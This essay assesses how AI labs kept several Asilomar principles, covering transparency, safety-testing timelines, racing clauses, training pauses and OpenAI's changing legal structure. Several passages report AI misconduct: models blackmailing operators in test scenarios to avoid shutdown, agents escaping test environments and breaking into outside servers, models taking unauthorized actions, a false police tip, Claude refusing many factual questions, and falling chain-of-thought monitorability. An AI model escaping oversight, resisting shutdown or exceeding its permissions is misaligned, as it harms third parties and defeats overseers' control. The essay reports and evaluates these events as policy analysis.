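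OpenAI tested a different approach in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version at first, citing the danger of spam and fake news, but it described the model's design and size, so a competent laboratory could have built something similar. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the caution was a publicity stunt.

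In March 2023, OpenAI did roughly the reverse with GPT-4, selling access to the model while keeping the method secret. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

Google DeepMind had kept more of the old academic habits. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher review process and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper he could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Another employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than its rivals, and had blocked another that exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to the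 company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure this trend with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what the developers disclose, such as the sources of their training data and the wages they pay people to label it.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average out of 100 | Method |
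|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The team searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports on the same indicators |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Companies or the team wrote reports on revised, stricter indicators |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first two editions of the index, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the third. The average score rose in 2024 and then fell sharply, but the method changed each time. Some of the rise probably came from asking companies directly, and some of the fall probably came from harder questions.

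Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, a drop that no change of indicators can explain. Six companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero for basic information about their models. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

IBM scored 95 in the same edition, and xAI scored 14. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on incentives across the industry. This is only partly persuasive, because IBM sells to other businesses, which tend to ask more questions than the public does, and it is not competing to build the most capable model.

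### Secrecy as a safety measure

Some people who withheld methods believed secrecy was the responsible choice. In January 2016, a year before Asilomar, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He explained that "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. OpenAI published the email in 2024.

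Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) makes the most careful case that openness about how to build AI could make a race more dangerous, even if everyone who publishes means well. Suppose one lab is two years ahead of its rivals. It can use some of that time for safety work and still finish first. If it publishes its methods, its rivals catch up, and any lab that stops to test its system may lose.

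The risk of misuse provides a separate argument. In computer security, researchers usually publish a flaw once the manufacturer has had time to fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against copying this custom in AI without thought. A software company can fix a bug in days, but nobody can quickly change the public's tendency to believe a convincing fake.

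These are good arguments for keeping some things from some people, but they do not justify most of what the labs withhold. Bostrom himself favoured openness about safety work and wanted outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans and goals. Hiding data workers' wages does not protect anyone from a dangerous model. It is also hard to believe that a lab is withholding information for safety when, as with the GPT-4 report, it would have withheld the same information for competitive reasons.

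One way to tell the two motives apart is to see whether a lab will show an independent auditor or regulator what it hides from rivals. The model reports for the EU's AI Office are a step toward such disclosure. OpenAI's record with outside auditors in 2026 is more mixed.

### Joint papers and incident reports

Researchers at rival labs continued to work together while their employers published less. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's institute. Shane Legg, Bengio and Evans were also co-authors. The paper is about the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. While this reasoning remains legible, people can read it and sometimes catch a model planning something it should not do. Korbak and colleagues feared that new training methods could take away this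 ability. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models.

None of the companies made a commitment in response to the paper. About a year later, monitorability had fallen in OpenAI's Astra models, and one of its lead authors, who by then worked at OpenAI, was trying to find out why.

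Anthropic provided the best evidence of openness in 2026 by publishing its own failures. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned despite this error, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it added cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies.

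These disclosures were embarrassing, and they let other labs check for the same mistake. But Anthropic decided what to publish and when. In July one of its models had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic was also one of the companies that did not prepare their own reports for the 2025 Transparency Index. Four days after Anthropic's October disclosure, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported on an open letter whose signatories want companies to make such breaches public.

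### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Few companies have invited outsiders to examine such a serious failure. But a letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited New York Times reporting that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the operation. According to three former employees, Altman publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.

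Less than three weeks later OpenAI dismissed those three employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and he and Balesni were the lead authors on the joint monitorability paper.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

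Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI had told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models monitorable. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. All three denied leaking a story about the Astra models to the press.

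Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so conduct they considered normal in August might have looked like a violation by October.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals probably made trust harder to maintain. Employees who do not know which conversations with auditors are allowed will have fewer of them. The researchers claim that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organizations. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024), describing a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the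 risks of AGI.

On the day the researchers published their letter, Bengio told people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model.

There is a good case against Bengio's advice to leave. Korbak could help METR investigate Hugging Face because he worked at OpenAI, and if everyone like him leaves, the next auditor may have no one inside to contact. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, which gave him an interest in researchers leaving. His account of his own career is harder to dismiss. He signed the Puerto Rico letter and the Asilomar principles, yet he writes that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings and changed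 course only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Verdicts on principles 2, 3 and 4

The Research Funding principle (2) has been partly kept. Safety research has received money alongside investment in AI every year since Asilomar, and it now has far more than anyone in Puerto Rico had to spend. But its share of total AI investment has probably shrunk, and the one lab that promised a specific amount later abandoned that commitment.

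Principle 3, Science-Policy Link, is being followed. Governments now employ people who can test advanced models, and researchers brief them regularly. The institutes' new names reflect a change in political priorities, but the principle requires exchange between researchers and policymakers, not a particular policy. The most doubtful part is whether that exchange is "healthy", given how much people in the industry have spent on elections.

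Principle 4, Research Culture, narrowly counts as partly kept. The leading labs have clearly moved away from transparency about how they build models, and if the principle covered only transparency, it would count as broken. It is partly kept because researchers at rival companies cooperate and Anthropic has been willing to publish its failures. Outsiders cannot test whether researchers trust each other, but the events of October 2026 give little reason to think that trust is growing.

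## Cooperating so as not to cut corners on safety

Under Race Avoidance (principle 5), teams that develop AI should not cut corners on safety standards, and they should "actively cooperate" to keep one another from doing so. A quick release counts against a lab only if the lab saved time by skimping on safety work.

In 2017 Conn wrote that AI builders had "plenty of incentive to race to be first", because the winner would get the money and prestige. Hardly anyone was selling a general-purpose AI system then, but that changed with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

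### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google already had a similar chatbot but had not released it to the public, partly because the chatbot made things up. In February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard. In April, Bloomberg reported that a Google employee who tried Bard before the launch had called it "a pathological liar". It also reported that the head of Google's AI ethics reviews had overruled members of her team who judged Bard unready. She replied that Bard was a limited experiment and that a group of senior executives had made the final decision.

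Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine the same month, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within days, the chatbot had threatened some users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. The newspaper later reported that Microsoft had tested a version in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The Indian test is stronger evidence of cutting corners than the strange conversations, because the board was the sort of cooperation that principle 5 calls for, and one of its two members bypassed it.

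*Racing Dynamics*, an online reference article, overstates the case when it treats ChatGPT's launch as proof that norms of cooperation collapse under competitive pressure. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of safety work that included attacks on the model by outside experts. Forecasters hired by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would slow the race. OpenAI went ahead in March anyway, which the principle allows, because the testing was long compared with that for earlier and later releases.

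### From months of testing to days

OpenAI spent much less time testing the safety of its later models. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the safety team had one week to test GPT-4o, and that the company had invited staff to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

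The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers just days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Some people testing the o3 model had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testing revealed some of that model's dangerous capabilities only after two months.

OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, largely by automating its tests. Four days after the newspaper's report, it revised its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under this framework, every covered model goes through automated tests with preset warning scores. If the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, wants more evidence, it can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by human experts. OpenAI says it needs methods suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment".

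This argument has some merit. A computer can run in an afternoon what took a team weeks in 2022, and a count of days ignores the difference. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, while the GPT-4 tester was describing unexpected ones. Outside testers also lost time, and OpenAI's automation does not obviously make them any faster. The reports rest on anonymous sources, but they agree with each other, and OpenAI disputed the interpretation more than the dates. On balance, OpenAI was probably cutting corners. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), twelve former employees told the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more.

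Several companies also released models before publishing the reports meant to show that the models were safe. OpenAI launched its Deep Research agent in early February 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. Google took about as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and xAI, Musk's lab, sold Grok 4 for several weeks that summer before publishing one. Until a report came out, rivals and outside experts could not check the company's safety work, while millions of people could already use the model. The delay does not prove that the tests were late.

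### Clauses about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI set out in advance when a rival's conduct would justify weaker safeguards. This differs from cutting a test from months to days, which a lab may do simply because it is in a hurry.

The clause concerns models that reach one of two danger levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. "High" models make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" ones open up new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets itself these conditions:

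- It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must "publicly acknowledge" that it is making the change.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

The first condition is weaker than it looks because it is easiest to meet when the world is already in the most danger. Suppose a rival releases a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon and has almost no safeguards against misuse. Anyone who wants such help can get it from the rival, so a second poorly guarded model adds little to the total risk. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but the minimum it sets depends on how careful the worst lab is. If that lab's safeguards rate 2 on some ten-point scale, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still comply.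 A third lab with a similar clause could then cite both of them to justify weakening its own safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The requirement to announce any change restrains the company, since a lab with no such clause could loosen its safeguards quietly. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and it has kept the framework as a whole. Its compliance document for European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes the earlier framework as the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

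Anthropic put a similar provision in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, before OpenAI did. Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then admit how dangerous the situation was and press the American government to regulate.

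But Anthropic's main promise was stronger than OpenAI's. When Anthropic introduced its policy in September 2023, it said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. This condition depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Time, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

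Anthropic's old rule required it to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but the new rule lets it continue if it is in second place or believes it is. If every lab adopted the new rule, only the leader would ever have to wait, and it could avoid waiting by letting another lab catch up. By the report's scale, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment, although it did so openly and gave its reasons.

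A respectable argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops and the careless ones do not, the careless ones set the standard for everybody. *The Role of Cooperation* (2019) treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies may all prefer a safer outcome but each needs some assurance that the others will act responsibly too. Kaplan's reasoning fits that description well. But principle 5 was supposed to provide that assurance, and a lab gives its rivals less of it by making its own caution depend on its place in the race.

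### What rivals have done together

The main permanent body for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical papers on subjects such as testing for biological risks, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

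In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about attempts at misuse, worrying new capabilities, and flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards. This can help a good deal, because a trick that makes one company's model explain how to grow a pathogen often works on other companies' models too. A warning from the company that discovers it lets the others block it before it spreads.

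Outsiders cannot tell how much the members share, because the exchanges are confidential, as they must be when they concern security flaws. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to catch Chinese companies that copied their models by training on the models' answers. This helps safety somewhat, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it mainly protects the members' business. In 2025, neither xAI nor any Chinese company belonged to the forum.

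OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some outer safeguards so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved, and both published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. It was much more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with obviously harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their operators in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. OpenAI found that Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to break their safeguards. When asked factual questions without internet access, Claude refused to answer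 up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more of the questions but also gave more wrong answers.

This exercise is the best single piece of evidence that anyone has kept principle 5. Each company let its closest competitor look for faults in its models and publish them, and each learned something that its own tests had missed or understated. But the exercise covered models that were already on sale, so it could not delay their launch. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue.

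Cooperation can also create legal trouble. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to their companies' chatbots sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the subscribers' claim that the four companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would require, which would leave customers with worse products for their money.

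Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. For principle 5, Altman is probably right, because companies in many industries agree on safety standards without breaking the law, and following the principle does not require anyone to agree on a pace. OpenAI promises in a policy statement to work on such standards with other frontier labs "with or without government support".

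### The pauses of 2026

Before 2026, no leading lab had publicly stopped training its best models for the sake of safety. OpenAI did so twice in three months.

The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the closed environments in which it trains models and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. The new monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched, an expense that a company trying to save money on safety would not have chosen.

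The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's account, monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated and closed the gap. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) adds that the model had reached a public chatbot service and that the pause also covered any use of these models with tools.

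OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, five days after it began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI set that condition itself and apparently also decided when it had met it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current system, which has one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. EconoTimes reported the same day that the California attorney general had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments.

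During the second pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was too inclined to do things nobody had authorized. The company's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful to the company. AI executives met President Trump at the White House on the same day as the conference, so a show of caution was useful too. Still, by holding the model back then, OpenAI gave up some commercial advantage for safety, whatever else it gained.

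Astra's development had already tested one of OpenAI's written rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, when a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. On 18 August, it reported that many Astra jobs were still on hold but some training and evaluation continued under its strictest security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI followed its rule, because that depends on when it finished specifying the safeguards and whether "might" was enough to trigger the halt.

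### Whether any rival paused too

Anthropic also paused some training, but the way it did so shows how little it was coordinating with OpenAI. In August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic relied on a 186-page risk report. But at the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. It had also suspended some cybersecurity tests and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

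For part of the summer both companies had apparently slowed down, while the public, and perhaps each company, believed that only one had. A secret pause may make a lab's own models safer, but it cannot reassure a competitor deciding whether to risk waiting. In August the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to the yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. He conceded that the comparison failed because the labs had no formal agreement. Without one, any other lab was free to overtake OpenAI when it stopped again in September.

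No rival seems to have joined OpenAI's pause in training from 20 September to 1 October. Google and Meta had also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, but neither appears to have announced a similar pause.

Anthropic's next delay was more deliberate. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he described the decision as proactive and not prompted by any incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is the clearest case of a lab accepting a competitive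 disadvantage before anything had gone wrong. Nine months earlier Anthropic had weakened its written promise to pause, so its conduct in November was better than that change suggested it would be.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked for something more reliable in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the two companies' pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". This goes further than principle 5, but verification would also help with the principle's narrower aim, since a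 lab that could see its rivals testing properly would have less reason to skimp on its own tests.

### Does staying at the frontier raise standards?

Stuart Russell, who helped organize the Puerto Rico meeting, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the leaders of AI labs felt unable to leave the race. His testimony is second-hand, and he appeared as an expert for Musk, but he has known many of these leaders for years and the labs' own documents support him. Kaplan gave much the same explanation for dropping the pause commitment. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that the company would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI and start helping it, but nobody has yet done anything like this.

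The labs reply that if they left, less careful companies would take their place, whereas by staying they can show everyone else how to do better. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "race to the top", in which companies build carefully, succeed commercially and compete on safety.

Some of the evidence supports him. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In footnotes to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies had adopted capability thresholds, the levels at which a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI and Meta probably would not have given the same ideas as much attention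 if they had come from a small research institute.

But labs also copy each other's loopholes. Anthropic's footnote about careless rivals came six months before OpenAI's clause, and both companies would have found it harder to defend such a provision alone. Governments also deserve part of the credit for the frameworks, since many companies wrote theirs only after promising to at the Seoul summit. The leading labs have raised the others' standards, but only to a level that would be alarming at an airline or a nuclear plant. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

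Amodei no longer thinks the race to the top is enough. He wrote in the same September essay that investing in risk prevention would not fully address the dangers unless companies also slowed the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. He still rejects stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he argues that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress. American companies are rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones, so they cannot gain that much time by themselves. He wants an early pause followed by an attempt at an international deal. His argument depends on how long the safety work will take. A leading lab can use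 its advantage to do a few months of work and stay in front, as Anthropic is now trying to do, but no lab's good example will be enough if the work takes a decade.

### Verdict on principle 5

Leading AI companies have partly kept the Race Avoidance principle, mostly through their actions in 2025 and 2026. From the launch of Bard to the shortened tests of o3, they repeatedly saved time by doing less safety work, and on the record up to the spring of 2025 alone, the principle would count as broken. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and both have given up weeks of training to improve their safeguards.

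The cooperative half of the principle is still the weaker one, because each company decided for itself when to pause, on what conditions, and when to resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues that labs should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before they continue it. If rivals adopted that rule together and let outsiders read the documents, they would have the kind of safety standard that principle 5 assumed in 2017.

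## Sharing the benefits and the wealth

The weeks of training that OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026 were expensive because so much money now depends on their models. Two of the Asilomar principles concern who should gain from AI. Shared Benefit (14) covers the use of the technology, and Shared Prosperity (15) covers the income and wealth that come from it. A farmer who identifies a crop disease with a free chatbot gains under principle 14. If a tax on AI profits paid part of a retired person's pension, he would gain under principle 15 even if he never used AI.

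### Who can use AI

In spring 2026 roughly 900 million people used OpenAI's products every week, and a little over 50 million paid for a subscription, according to company figures in Particle.news' *Leak of OpenAI Cap Table Highlights Microsoft's Big Stake*. About 17 users in 18 paid nothing. OpenAI earns advertising revenue from many of them. It has also used free offers to win customers, and in November 2025 it began giving people in India a free year of its cheapest paid plan.

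Open-weight models make users less dependent on such offers. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a model, adapt it and keep using it even if the developer later raises its prices or closes. The best ones are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. But the largest need expensive machines, so most people who benefit from them use a copy hosted by someone else.

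People in rich countries still use AI far more than people in poor ones. Microsoft researchers estimated in January 2026 that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global South. The gap had grown by nearly a percentage point in six months. Price explains only part of the gap, because many people cannot get online at all. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income ones. Where people have a connection, free tools spread quickly. The Microsoft researchers estimated that people in Africa used the free chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

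A study of ChatGPT by OpenAI staff and outside economists looks more encouraging. It found that by May 2025, use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Both findings can be true, because fast growth from a very small base adds few users.

Some of the people FLI consulted about principle 14 anticipated this problem. In FLI's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE wanted to add that people should benefit regardless of their wealth or their country's GDP. Susan Craw read the principle as covering AI technologies taken together, which seems right, and on that reading a program that helps only a few hundred surgeons does not breach it.

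### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI is the best case for studying principle 15, because its founders began with a stronger promise than the principle and then revised it twice. OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and its aim as building "value for everyone rather than shareholders". Its legal form was consistent with that promise, because an American charity has no shareholders and may not distribute profits. Staff could earn salaries, but everything else had to serve the mission.

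OpenAI's founders then worked out what the research would cost. OpenAI (2024) published emails from July 2017, six months after Asilomar, in which Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk and Greg Brockman that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. He still thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. That summer Musk and the others agreed to add a for-profit company, but they fell out when Musk demanded a majority of the shares and full control. Musk left the board in February 2018.

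OpenAI (2019) introduced the second form, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money. If one of them invested $10 million and the stake earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion.

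This cap of a hundredfold return would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that almost no company ever has. The founders expected success on that scale, and planned lower caps for later investors. But *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in just under four years. OpenAI never confirmed the change.

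In 2024 OpenAI explored ending the nonprofit's control. It gave up that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, and in October 2025 it adopted its third form. The business became a public benefit corporation, which may pay its shareholders without limit but must pursue a stated mission and consider other people's interests as well as theirs. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former staff held 47%.

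| Legal form | What investors and staff could earn | What the nonprofit was due |
|---|---|---|
| Charity (2015) | Salaries only | Everything |
| Capped-profit company (2019) | Up to a negotiated multiple, 100 times for the first investors | Everything above the caps |
| Public benefit corporation (2025) | No limit | 26% of the shares, and more if the price rises over tenfold after 15 years |

The right to extra shares in the last row is a warrant, which this comparison excludes. Let V be the company's total value and C the sum of all the caps. Under the 2019 terms, somewhat simplified, the nonprofit would get nothing until V passed C, and V − C after that. Under the 2025 terms, it gets 0.26V from the first dollar. The old terms pay more once V is greater than about 1.35C. The nonprofit therefore gave up its claim on the most extreme success in exchange for a smaller share that it was much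 more likely to receive. That trade is sensible if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary very profitable company, but poor if AI produces wealth on the scale that worried people at Asilomar.

OpenAI probably decided to drop the cap on investors' returns because it needed their money. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to cut its planned investment sharply if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Sam Altman gave a different explanation in May 2025, saying that the cap had made sense when a single company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This isn't convincing, because if competition keeps returns below the cap, the cap costs investors nothing and they have little reason to want it removed.

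Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing, which valued its shares and its rights to further shares at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.025% of its assets. American private foundations must normally pay out about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. 2025 is a harsh year to judge it by, since it began the year with only $14 million and received its new stake in late October. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks, but he did not say when the Foundation would spend the money.

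People disagree about whether the Foundation is independent enough to spend its wealth well. On paper it controls the company, because it appoints every director and can replace them at any time. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, adds that a special share preserves this control even if the Foundation sells all its ordinary stock. The Foundation could therefore sell shares to fund grants without losing control of the company. But Aguilar asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

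### Musk v. Altman

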